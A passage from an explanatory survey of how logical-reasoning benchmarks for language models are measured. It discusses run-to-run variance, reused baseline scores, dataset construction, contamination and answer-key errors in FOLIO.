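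A model can also answer the same question differently each time, and these calculations leave out that source of chance. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured it by running every system 30 times on each of six tasks. It compared ten prompting and search strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, and twelve models with a single simple prompt. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its closest rival in 88%. Running each of those two strategies once would therefore fail to show the better one ahead almost a quarter of the time.

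Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread, among its possible sources.

| Share of the variance | Comparison of strategies | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by all measured factors | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| of which shifts between whole runs | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| of which number of tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

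Most of the explained part comes from how hard individual questions are and from differences in which tasks and questions each system does well on. Shifts between whole runs are small, so a system rarely does better or worse on everything in a given run. The unexplained quarter is what remains after the analysis accounts for the system, the question and the combination of the two. It is presumably mostly answers that change from one run to the next, and these changes partly cancel out in an average over many questions.

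Pan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible, but Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases more. Their six tasks include arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing but no logic dataset, so the exact percentages may not apply to FOLIO. Still, Logic-LM's lead of 17 questions comes from one reply per question, and Pan and colleagues don't estimate how much that lead would change in a second run.

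### Old scores in new papers

A model's score can remain in use after the model is no longer available. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, August 2026) compared a new solver system with chain-of-thought and Logic-LM on five datasets.

| Dataset | SymbolLKG | Logic-LM | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.00% | 83.20% | 98.79% |
| LogicalDeduction | 90.81% | 87.63% | 75.25% |
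| ProofWriter | 73.60% | 79.66% | 68.11% |
| FOLIO | 71.39% | 78.92% | 70.58% |
| AR-LSAT | 57.85% | 43.04% | 35.06% |
| Average | 78.73% | 74.49% | 69.56% |

All ten scores that Fan and colleagues report for chain-of-thought and Logic-LM match Pan and colleagues' 2023 GPT-4 results to the second decimal place. New runs would almost certainly not have reproduced them so exactly. Fan and colleagues do not name GPT-4 as the source and describe the chain-of-thought scores only as "a strong proprietary model baseline". Their own system uses a different model, Llama 3.3 70B.

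The average nine-point lead over chain-of-thought therefore mixes the effect of the new method with the effect of a different model. Fan and colleagues give no chain-of-thought scores for Llama 3.3 on these datasets, so readers can't separate the two. On FOLIO, SymbolLKG leads chain-of-thought by less than one point, so it is unclear whether the method helps or hurts. Llama 3.3 might score more than 71.39% without a solver.

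### Every method on the same questions

Canoğlu and Qara avoided this problem in their November 2026 paper. They ran every method on the same five models and, for FOLIO, on the 182 questions that Olausson and colleagues had kept. They also fixed each model's reasoning setting before the tests and used it for all methods.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.4% | 83.5% | 81.3% |
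| GPT-5 Nano | 76.4% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.9% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.2% | 85.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 83.5% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
| Mean | 80.9% | 83.1% | 78.0% |

These results show the same disagreement as in 2023. On average, Logic-LM scores 2.2 points above chain-of-thought, and LINC scores 2.9 points below it. The questions and models are the same this time, so differences in them can't explain why one solver method beats chain-of-thought and the other doesn't. However, Logic-LM's lead is much smaller than the eight points Pan and colleagues found, and with Grok 4.3 it is only one question.

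The methods still differ in several ways in Canoğlu and Qara's experiment. Logic-LM keeps its chain-of-thought fallback, LINC keeps its repeated sampling and vote, and each method has its own prompts. Canoğlu and Qara also had to add instructions to the Logic-LM prompts, because recent models often answered the question directly or added explanations that the original program could not read. The experiment therefore compares complete methods and does not show which part of each is responsible for its score.

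Canoğlu and Qara also show how little 182 questions can establish about one model. They propose a method in which a model writes a proof and Prover9 checks each step. If the model answers "uncertain", Prover9 tries to settle the question using the original premises and the steps that passed. This method averaged 88.4% on FOLIO, 5.3 points more than Logic-LM, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 8.5 points. It beat Logic-LM with all five models, but after a correction for the number of tests, only its 9.4-point lead with GPT-5 Nano was statistically significant, and its 8.2-point lead with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was not.

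Canoğlu and Qara found that chain-of-thought beats Logic-LM on ProofWriter with four of the five models they tested, whereas Pan and colleagues found in 2023 that Logic-LM did better. Canoğlu and Qara used 225 questions with proof depths from 1 to 5, and kept Pyke as Logic-LM's solver. Chain-of-thought averaged 87.0%, about 19 points more than in the Logic-LM paper. Logic-LM averaged 81.6%, only two points more than with GPT-4 in 2023, and LINC averaged 96.4%, two points less than in 2023.

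## How much depends on which dataset is used?

The choice of dataset can change a model's score by 60 points, whereas the choice of solver or scoring rule can change its score on a single dataset by about 20. Luo and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a small language model from Google, separately on each of ten logical reasoning datasets and tested it on new questions from the same dataset. It scored 100% on one dataset and 37.94% on another.

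### Where the questions come from

Computer programs generated the questions in RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. Each program chooses facts and rules as logical formulas, works out the answer from them, and turns each formula into English with a template, a sentence with gaps for names and properties. It can produce any number of questions at any proof depth, but the language is repetitive. *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 108 different words in the test questions of a later version of PrOntoQA, compared with 7,785 in ReClor.

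A model trained on thousands of questions generated by a program may learn patterns in how the program writes them instead of logic. For example, if the program put "not" into more false statements than true ones, a model could score better than guessing by looking for "not". In the GLoRE study, Liu and colleagues suspect a similar problem with NaN-NLI, a dataset about negation. The small version of RoBERTa scored 90.02% on it after training, 14 points more than GPT-4.

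LogiQA, ReClor and AR-LSAT take their questions from examinations that professional examiners wrote for people, so the language is varied and the arguments resemble real ones. However, examiners assume everyday knowledge, which a model can sometimes use in place of logic. There are also only a few thousand questions, and many were public before the models were trained.

For other datasets, researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write the questions. These questions also use varied language, but Luo and colleagues note that crowdsourcing is expensive and often introduces biases that inflate models' scores. Trained annotators wrote FOLIO, but this took so much work that the dataset is small, and its answer key still contains errors.

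### One model trained on ten datasets

The table shows Flan-T5's score after training on each dataset. The last column gives the same model's average over the test questions of all ten datasets.

| Training dataset | Source of questions | Training examples | Score on same dataset | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbductionRule-Animal | Generated | 23,100 | 100.00% | 50.88% |
| RuleBERT | Generated | 56,000 | 99.69% | 34.61% |
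| ProofWriter | Generated | 69,814 | 99.42% | 23.42% |
| CLUTRR | Generated | 10,100 | 97.22% | 50.17% |
| LogicNLI | Generated | 16,000 | 82.60% | 31.49% |
| αNLI | Written by people | 169,654 | 78.26% | 44.00% |
| αARCT | Written by people | 2,420 | 72.31% | 45.02% |
| FOLIO | Written by people | 1,004 | 66.66% | 46.36% |
| ANLI | Written by people | 162,865 | 61.16% | 21.03% |
| LogiQA | Examinations | 7,376 | 37.94% | 43.32% |

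The five generated datasets have the five highest scores. The amount of training data doesn't explain this. ANLI has more than twice as many training examples as any generated dataset, and CLUTRR has only slightly more than LogiQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that the generated questions contain patterns that a model can learn without learning the underlying logic.

The last column partly supports them. The model trained on ProofWriter scored 99.42% on ProofWriter, but its average over all ten datasets implies only about 15% on the other nine. That is worse than guessing on most of them, so weak logical reasoning can't be the whole reason. Flan-T5 writes its answer as text, and after training on 70,000 ProofWriter questions it probably wrote "true" or "false" even when the correct answer was a name or "entailment". The model trained on LogiQA had the lowest score on its own dataset but averaged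 about 44% on the other nine.

Training on a dataset also teaches a model the dataset's conventions. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-4 without solved examples on a second set of CLUTRR questions, which ask how two members of a family are related. GPT-4 scored 9%, while a version of Flan-T5 trained on all ten datasets scored 100%. GPT-3.5 did about as badly as GPT-4, and when the researchers looked at its errors, they found that it often replied that the relationship could not be determined. This reply is sometimes defensible. In the question about Timothy, his son James and James's brother John, the answer key lists Timothy as John's father, but John could be a half-brother with a different father. Flan-T5 had learned to ignore that possibility from 10,100 training examples.

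### Longer proofs and more premises

Datasets also differ in how much logic each question requires. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a complexity score in *Logical Phase Transitions*. They translated each question into first-order logic and added up points for each logical symbol: 1 for "and" or "or", 2 for "not", "all" or "some", 3 for "if … then" and 3.5 for "either … or, but not both". They then added 2 points for each step of reasoning and took the square root of the total.

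The problem about Ada and her tea has two rules, each with one "all" and one "if … then", and its proof has two steps. The total is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, so the problem's complexity is about 3.7.

Zhang and colleagues sorted their test questions into nine groups by complexity and tested 16 models. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score 33.3%.

| Complexity group | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
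|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 100.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| 6 | 70.1% | 53.7% | 70.4% |
| 7 | 45.5% | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 32.0% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| 9 (most complex) | 34.3% | 36.2% | 43.5% |

The same model can therefore score almost perfectly or little better than guessing, depending on which questions a dataset contains. The models' ranking also changes. Qwen3-14B is nine points ahead of GPT-4.1 Mini in group 5 but 21 points behind it in group 8.

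Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy stays stable up to a critical complexity and then collapses, as water suddenly freezes at a certain temperature. Qwen3-14B fits this description fairly well, since it loses 38 points between groups 6 and 8. GPT-4.1 Mini doesn't, because its accuracy falls by a few points in most groups and never suddenly collapses. The complexity score is also only a slight improvement on counting steps. Its correlation with accuracy is −0.39 before they take the square root, compared with −0.37 for the number of steps alone. (A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell in exact proportion to complexity, and 0 would mean no linear relation.)

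Complex problems usually have more premises, so models might fail on them because there is more to read. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing problems with similar numbers of premises. Accuracy fell from 96.77% on the simplest problems to 85.39% on the most complex among those with up to five premises, and from 77.78% to 49.57% among those with about 14 to 17. The most complex short problems and the simplest long ones have almost the same complexity score, and accuracy on them differs by less than eight points. In this experiment, logical complexity seems to matter more than the number of premises. However, Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that proof depth and text length had effects of similar size in much longer problems.

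These models mostly wrote short answers. The longest in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of answer length had 415 tokens, while Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed at least 64,000 and found that GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a proof depth of 16. The depth at which accuracy falls therefore depends on the model and its reasoning allowance. A dataset that stops at depth 5, as ProofWriter does, can still separate weak models from strong ones but is too shallow to show where the strong ones fail.

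### Two labels or three

Two evaluations that use ProofWriter may give models different tests, because the dataset has both a two-label and a three-label version. In GLoRE, Liu and colleagues use two labels, "yes" and "no", for both ProofWriter and RuleTaker. Pan and colleagues use three labels for ProofWriter in their Logic-LM experiments, and Zhang and colleagues also use three.

GPT-4 scored 59.66% on the two-label version in GLoRE and 68.11% on the three-label version in Pan and colleagues' chain-of-thought test. The gap is wider than the raw scores suggest, because guessing would score 50% on the first and 33.3% on the second. If guessing is set to 0 and a perfect score to 100, GPT-4 got 19 on the two-label version and 52 on the three-label version, even though Pan and colleagues took their questions from the hardest part of the dataset.

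An extra label should make a test harder, so something else must have helped GPT-4. Pan and colleagues gave it two solved examples and let it write out its reasoning, whereas the GLoRE figure comes from a zero-shot test. The labels may also have contributed, because a reader who doesn't know about the closed-world assumption can't answer "unknown" in the two-label version. The published scores don't show how much each difference mattered.

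### Questions that knowledge can't answer

Chung and colleagues built DivLogicEval to stop models from using everyday knowledge in place of logic. A program generates formulas, checks the answer with a solver, and then replaces each letter in the formulas with an unrelated sentence from existing NLI datasets. One question links a crowd at a bus terminal, a contribution by someone called Beck and a woman's death, and the model must choose the conclusion least likely to be accurate. Everyday knowledge doesn't help here because the statements are unrelated. The test set has 900 questions with four options each.

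They also changed the scoring, because a model can pick the right option by luck. They put each question to the model four times and rotate the options, so that every option appears once in every position. The score for a question, which they call PartialCircular, is

(*c*/4) × (1 − *H*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers out of four. *H* is the entropy of the four answers, a measure of how much they vary. It is 0 if the model picks the same option every time and 1 if it picks a different one every time. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₄ *p*, where *p* is the share of the four answers that went to each option.

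If a model picks the correct option twice and two wrong options once each, *H* is 0.75 and the score is 2/4 × 0.25 = 0.125, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 0.5. A model that always answers "A" picks a different option each time the order changes, so it scores 0 instead of 25%. In one comparison, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 had almost the same accuracy, 32.4% and 32.2%, but GPT-4 scored higher on the new measure, 22.1 against 18.1, because its answers were more stable.

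To find out how much each dataset depends on logic, Chung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer correctly "without performing any logical reasoning".

| Dataset | Standard prompt | Told to avoid logic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 57.3% | 59.8% | +2.5 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 51.9% | 53.2% | +1.3 |
| DivLogicEval | 32.2% | 28.6% | −3.6 |

They conclude that other kinds of reasoning and knowledge from training contribute to scores on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0. That is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The changes are small, and the same paper's main results give GPT-3.5's zero-shot accuracy on DivLogicEval as 29.6%, not 32.2%. The two figures appear to be for the same test, yet they differ by about as much as the effect on ReClor. It is also unclear what the instruction could have suppressed, since the prompt for the main results already asks for an answer "without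 explanation" and the model therefore had no written reasoning to omit.

All the chat models in the study scored below 36% on DivLogicEval, where guessing would score 25%. Four graduate students averaged 86.7% on 60 questions, but Chung and colleagues had selected them for their skill at logic puzzles. The strange sentences account for only part of the difficulty, because GPT-4's accuracy rose from 32.2% to just 39.1% when it received the bare formulas instead. Forbidding the models to explain their answers probably lowered their scores more. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it replies, scored 51.3%, but it was tested on only the first 40 questions.

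### The same logic with and without a story

*Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares abstract and everyday versions of the same problems. Its benchmark, ContextHub, starts from 256 logical templates at four levels of difficulty. For each template, a program writes abstract versions with meaningless words, and the language model Claude 3 Opus writes versions about subjects such as geography, religion or health. Both kinds have the same logical structure and the same answer, which is "true", "false" or "N/A".

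The table gives F1 scores on deductive problems for GPT-4o and the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). An F1 score combines how often a model is right when it gives a certain answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. For the everyday versions, the table shows the lowest and highest scores across nine subjects.

| Level | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, everyday | Llama 3.1 8B, abstract | Llama 3.1 8B, everyday |
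|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 67.37–89.50 | 78.31 | 76.27–89.96 |
| 2 | 98.50 | 62.65–74.51 | 51.84 | 66.41–77.12 |
| 3 | 91.65 | 45.83–61.96 | 51.48 | 49.01–61.07 |
| 4 | 83.51 | 39.80–52.87 | 45.07 | 43.97–55.18 |

GPT-4o was much better at the abstract versions of the problems, while the small Llama model was usually a little better at the everyday ones. At level 4, GPT-4o led by 38 points on the abstract problems, but Llama beat it in eight of the nine everyday subjects. A researcher who tested only the abstract versions would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one who tested only the everyday versions.

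Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that context affects reasoning, but the everyday versions may also change the question. In one abstract problem from their 2024 preprint, the premises are that "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz" and that ybyz is false, and the task is to find the value of caunc. The answer is "false", because a true caunc would make ybyz true. In the everyday version, land that has experienced uplift or strong erosion will have tall, steep mountains. This area has none, and the question is whether it "can be determined" if erosion has shaped the land. A good reasoner could reply "yes", because the premises determine the answer, but the answer key still has "false". If many everyday questions have this form, some of GPT-4o's apparent errors are correct answers to a different question. That could also explain why such a capable model fell behind a small one.

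### Valid or merely believable

People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 language models for this bias with 160 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one syllogism, the premises are that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since things without engines may need oil too. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons".

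The models had to judge whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Poddar and colleagues scored every answer twice, once against a key for validity and once against a key for believability. On average, the models agreed with the validity key 81.7% of the time and with the believability key 56.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 99.6% on validity and 51.7% on believability.

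Poddar and colleagues describe the models as excellent at formal logic but struggling to judge plausibility. The results don't support the second claim, because nobody asked the models about plausibility. The answer keys for validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 syllogisms, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51.25% on believability, very close to Gemini's 51.7%.

The measure of belief bias, a model's accuracy on syllogisms where the two keys agree minus its accuracy where they disagree, has a similar problem. It averaged 10.8 points and was highest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9. The published totals imply the following numbers of syllogisms of each type.

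| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A program that rejected every syllogism would be right on 64 of the 82 where the keys agree (78%) and on 20 of the 78 where they disagree (26%). Its "belief bias" would be 52 points, even though the content of the syllogisms had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this program, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepted 93% of the valid syllogisms and many invalid ones, and its bias was −13.7 points.

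A fairer test compares each everyday syllogism with its nonsense version, because the logic is identical and only the believability changes. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer to both in 81% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 99.2%. So everyday content seems to affect some models, but it hardly affects the best ones in this study on arguments this short.

### Old and new examination questions

A model may also do well on a dataset because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Exam questions are especially prone to this because websites publish them with answers and explanations.

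LogiQA22, a dataset in GLoRE, offers a possible check. Liu and colleagues collected its 2022 questions after the release of ChatGPT and put them in the same format as the older questions in LogiQA 2.0.

| Model | LogiQA 2.0 | LogiQA22 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (smaller version, trained on the task) | 48.76% | 33.22% | −15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 72.25% | 58.49% | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.22% | 71.63% | −4.6 |
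| QwQ-32B | 85.70% | 86.30% | +0.6 |

The drop in GPT-4's score is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. LogiQA22 has 1,354 questions, so the margin of error is less than three points either way. If GPT-4 had memorised some of the older questions, its score would drop in this way on the newer ones.

GPT-4's accuracy would also fall if the newer questions were harder, and RoBERTa's result supports that explanation. RoBERTa is far too small to have memorised much of the web, and it was trained for this task on LogiQA's training questions, which are separate from the test questions. Even so, its accuracy fell slightly more than GPT-4's. But RoBERTa may have learned the style of the older examinations, which would have given it an advantage on LogiQA 2.0 that GPT-4 didn't have. Its fall therefore probably overstates how much harder the 2022 questions are.

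QwQ-32B did equally well on both sets, but the newer questions may still be harder. The model may reason well enough to cope with them, or it may have seen both sets in training. It came out years after the 2022 examinations, so LogiQA22 was no longer new when the model was trained. New questions are a good test for contamination only in models whose training data are older than the questions.

On this evidence, a change in the questions better explains most of GPT-4's drop than contamination does, because it also explains RoBERTa's. Contamination may account for a few points of GPT-4's drop, but the GLoRE scores alone aren't enough to establish that. Testing people on both sets under the same conditions would show directly whether the newer examination was harder.

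Chung and colleagues tested DivLogicEval for contamination more directly, in two ways. Its sentences come from two well-known public datasets. First they hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked GPT-3.5 to fill it in. A model that had memorised the questions could often do this, but GPT-3.5 reproduced the exact wording only 0.2% of the time. Then they trained a Llama 2 model further on the two source datasets. Its score on one of them, SNLI, rose by 12.7 points, but its score on DivLogicEval rose by only 1.2 points, from 26.9% to 28.1%. Knowing the sentences therefore helps little if the logic that connects them is new. The hidden-option test would also suit LogiQA. If GPT-4 could fill in missing options from the older examinations but not from those of 2022, that would be strong evidence of contamination.

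## How many recorded errors come from faulty answer keys?

A model also loses marks when its answer is correct and the answer key is wrong. FOLIO offers the clearest evidence, because several groups have checked its key. A problem can have faults in its English text, its logical formulas or its label. Most tests show the model only the English text and compare its answer with the label, so a faulty formula matters only if it led to a wrong label. In tests of translation into logic, a faulty formula directly lowers the model's score.

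### Faults that Olausson and colleagues found

Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of the 204 validation questions for their comparison of LINC with chain-of-thought. Ten had different numbers of premises and formulas, eight had formulas that gave a different answer from the label, and four had a formula with unbalanced parentheses. None of these faults proves that the label is wrong, and unbalanced parentheses in a formula can't affect a model that reads only the English text.

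The other 182 questions still had more serious faults. LINC and chain-of-thought both answered 21 of these questions incorrectly, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 to be ambiguous or wrongly specified.

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula for a premise, which made the label wrong | 5 |
| Premise that is only a sentence fragment | 4 |
| Name that could belong to an animal or to something else | 4 |
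| Unclear use of "either … or" | 2 |
| Misworded conclusion, which made the label wrong | 1 |

Chain-of-thought missed 45 questions and LINC missed 50, so these 16 account for about a third of each method's recorded errors. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out the 53 questions that only one method missed. But the 16 faults don't explain why the two methods' scores differ, since without those questions chain-of-thought would score 82.5% and LINC 79.5%, almost the same gap as before.

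Canoğlu and Qara's best method scored 88.4% on the same 182 questions, or about 21 errors per model. If the models missed all 16 faulty questions, about three quarters of those errors would not be evidence of poor reasoning.

### The 2026 audit

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked the whole validation set by hand. Two reviewers with training in logic each took half the data and then checked the other's half. In 9.1% of cases they disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, and in 10.2% they disagreed about whether the English was ambiguous. They settled these cases by discussion.

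The reviewers found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 instances (42.5%). Of these, 29 broke the grammar of first-order logic, and 88 were grammatical but didn't mean the same as the English. The English was ambiguous in 49 instances (17.8%). They also corrected 17 labels, which the paper gives as 8.4% of the dataset.

The 8.4% is 17 out of 202 conclusions. The 275 instances also include 73 stories, each containing a full set of premises, but only conclusions have labels. Dividing 17 by all 275 instances would give 6.2%.

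The 42.5% also depends on counting a whole story as wrong if one of its formulas is wrong. A story has about six sentences, and the validation set has about 640 in total. If each faulty instance contained just one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences would have wrong formulas.

Some errors in the answer keys are obvious. An earlier paper by largely the same group, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), found that the reference formula for "Each building is tall" means that no building is tall. For "Some fish may sting", the reference formula has the form "there is something that stings if it is a fish". Any object that isn't a fish makes this true, so the formula doesn't imply that fish exist. OpenAI's o3-mini translated both sentences correctly, but the comparison with the reference formulas counted both as errors.

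### Translation scores after correction

Brunello and colleagues then tested three models on translation, with both the original and the corrected formulas. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Model | Original formulas | Corrected formulas | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 13.1 |
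| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 11.0 |

With the corrected formulas, the order of the models stays the same, but Gemma's lead over GPT-4o mini grows from 2.5 points to 12.7. With the original formulas, even a perfect translator would have scored only about 57.5%, which limited how far a strong model could score above a weaker one.

Clearer instructions may also explain some of the gains in the second test. Each prompt lists the predicates and names that the model may use, and Brunello and colleagues corrected this list as well as the formulas in the answer key.

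These gains of 11 to 23 points are for translation into formulas. When a model instead chooses between "true", "false" and "uncertain", correcting 17 of 202 labels can raise its score by at most 8.4 points.

### The highest possible score

If 8.4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 91.6% on the original validation set. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels, whether by luck, by making the same mistakes as the annotators, or by memorising the answer key.

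Wrong labels also lower the scores of imperfect models. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. Suppose that the model is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong answers. Its expected score is then

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/2.

The first term covers correct answers to correctly labelled questions, and the second covers wrong answers that match a wrong label. The table uses *e* = 17/202.

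| True accuracy | Expected score | Share of recorded errors where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65.4% | 17% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 26% |
| 90% | 82.8% | 44% |
| 95% | 87.2% | 63% |
| 100% | 91.6% | 100% |

Faulty labels affect the scores of the best models most. In *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested models on 534 FOLIO questions based on Wikipedia articles. They then removed 74 questions that had wrong labels, typing errors, ambiguous wording, inconsistent premises, or missing or contradictory common knowledge. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.46% to 95.00%, while that of the much weaker LLaMA-13B rose only from 49.06% to 52.17%.

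These percentages correspond to 83 errors by GPT-4 before the removal and 23 after it. If its other answers stayed the same, 60 of the 83 errors (72%) were on the removed questions. GPT-4 would then have matched the key on only 14 of the 74 removed questions (19%), well below the 33.3% expected by chance. Wrong labels could produce such a low score, but so could a review that concentrated on GPT-4's errors. Such a review would miss faulty questions on which GPT-4 happened to agree with the key, and the 95.00% would be too high. Brunello and colleagues avoided this risk because their reviewers could not see the tested models' answers.

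### Sentences with two meanings

Some questions have no single correct answer. Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if it can defensibly be translated into two formulas with different meanings. A common cause is "either … or", which may or may not allow both options to be true. In one FOLIO premise, Ben is either from *The Simpsons* or funny. If a second premise established that Ben is funny, the conclusion that he is from *The Simpsons* would be false under the reading that rules out both, and "uncertain" under the reading that allows both.

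FOLIO's formulas treat "either ... or" inconsistently. Olausson and colleagues found that the formula for "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" allows an animal to be both, while the one for "A man is either kind or evil" doesn't allow a man to be both. In the corrected version, Brunello and colleagues always rule out both options being true together and mark the sentence as ambiguous.

The word "if" causes a similar problem. A sentence may state that an organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission, pays nothing to its owners and relies on donations. If this is a definition, an organisation without a charitable mission is not non-profit, but if it is an ordinary conditional, such an organisation could still be non-profit. A model that interprets the sentence differently from the annotator is marked wrong even though it made no logical mistake.

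An ambiguous sentence doesn't always affect the label, because the proof may not use it. The 17.8% is therefore not the share of questions with doubtful answers, so readers can't simply subtract it from the highest possible score.

### Checking the key with a theorem prover

An easier way to look for errors is to have a program derive each answer from the formulas and compare it with the label. In March 2026, Ni, Xiao and Liang did this for FOLIO in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* to prepare for testing an automatic assessor. They used Vampire, a theorem prover similar to Prover9.

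Vampire checks that the premises don't contradict one another, then derives an answer from the formulas, as Prover9 does in LINC. If the answer differs from the label, one language model diagnoses mistakes in the formulas and another repairs them. The cycle repeats until the answer matches the label or it reaches a limit on attempts.

Of 203 validation questions, 154 passed with their original formulas, ten passed after repair, and 39 remained unresolved. Ni and colleagues report label errors in 1.5% of the validation questions, which would put the highest possible score at 98.5%. Brunello and colleagues report a rate more than five times as high.

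The method can easily miss wrong labels because it assumes the label is correct. If the formulas are correct and the label is wrong, the repair step may change the formulas until they support the label. If both are wrong in the same way, they agree, and the question passes immediately. In five of the 16 faulty FOLIO questions that Olausson and colleagues described, a wrong formula had produced a matching wrong label. A formula that omits a fact can also pass if the label is "uncertain", since the missing fact only makes a proof harder to find.

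*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses the theorem prover Vampire to check models' reasoning. It explains that when the prover's result differs from the label, the program cannot determine whether the translation or the label is wrong, so someone has to read the English.

The repairs also had no effect on the scores that Ni and colleagues report. Both methods they tested receive only the English text, so only changes to labels could change their scores. Ni and colleagues scored both methods on all 203 questions, the same number as before the cleaning.

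### Errors in the reference proofs

Some researchers grade a model's reasoning by comparing it with a proof written by a person, and those proofs contain errors too. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined P-FOLIO, which adds such proofs to FOLIO. They first checked the formulas for 763 questions labelled "true" or "false", and only 409 sets supported the label. In 75 of the 354 failures, the conclusion used a predicate that appeared in no premise. In another 45, the same thing had different names in different formulas.

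The researchers kept 386 questions, had o3-mini translate each proof step into logic, and used Z3 to check whether the step followed from the premises or earlier steps cited for it. In 202 proofs (52.3%), every step passed and the proof reached the right conclusion.

Of the 230 steps that Z3 rejected, 191 did follow from the full set of premises, and the annotators had only cited the wrong support or too little of it. The researchers examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to o3-mini's translation and 7 to FOLIO's own formulas. In one human error, the premise was that a Harry Styles song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and the annotator concluded that it was neither.

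A model that cites all the necessary premises could therefore be right even when it disagrees with the reference proof. The check is also imperfect, since 4 of 50 sampled translations that passed it were not faithful to the English.

### Several versions of one dataset

Each of these groups produced its own cleaned version of FOLIO.

| Version | Starting set | Questions left | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
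| Olausson and colleagues | 204 validation questions | 182 | Removed faulty questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 534 questions based on Wikipedia | 460 | Removed faulty questions |
| Ni and colleagues | 203 validation questions | 203 | Repaired formulas |
| Brunello and colleagues | 202 validation questions | 202 | Corrected formulas and labels |
| Ansari and Liza | 868 true/false questions with proofs | 386 | Removed questions with unusable formulas |

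Two papers that report results on a cleaned FOLIO may have used different tests. In 2023, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting scored 75.3% on Olausson and colleagues' 182 questions and 95.00% on Zhang and colleagues' 460. The second set leaves out the stories that annotators wrote from logical templates, on which earlier models did especially poorly. The prompts also differed, so cleaning explains only part of the 20-point gap.

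Removing faulty questions can make a test easier if long and complicated questions are more likely to contain mistakes. Correcting the faulty questions keeps them in the test but requires a decision about every ambiguous sentence. Brunello and colleagues published the old and new labels side by side, so researchers who saved a model's answers can score them against both without running the model again.

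Answer-key errors can also spread to newer benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks contained errors copied unchanged from older ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question. Its examples come from mathematics and general knowledge, but several logic benchmarks also reuse older datasets.

### Other logic datasets

FOLIO's error rate is higher than is typical of datasets that a program generates from formulas. In *Beyond Correctness*, GPT-4o translated questions into logic and Vampire derived the answers. When the formulas ran, these answers matched the labels 99.9% of the time on a later version of PrOntoQA, 99.2% on ProofWriter and 70.9% on FOLIO. Allowing up to three translation attempts favours agreement, but the researchers did so for all three datasets.

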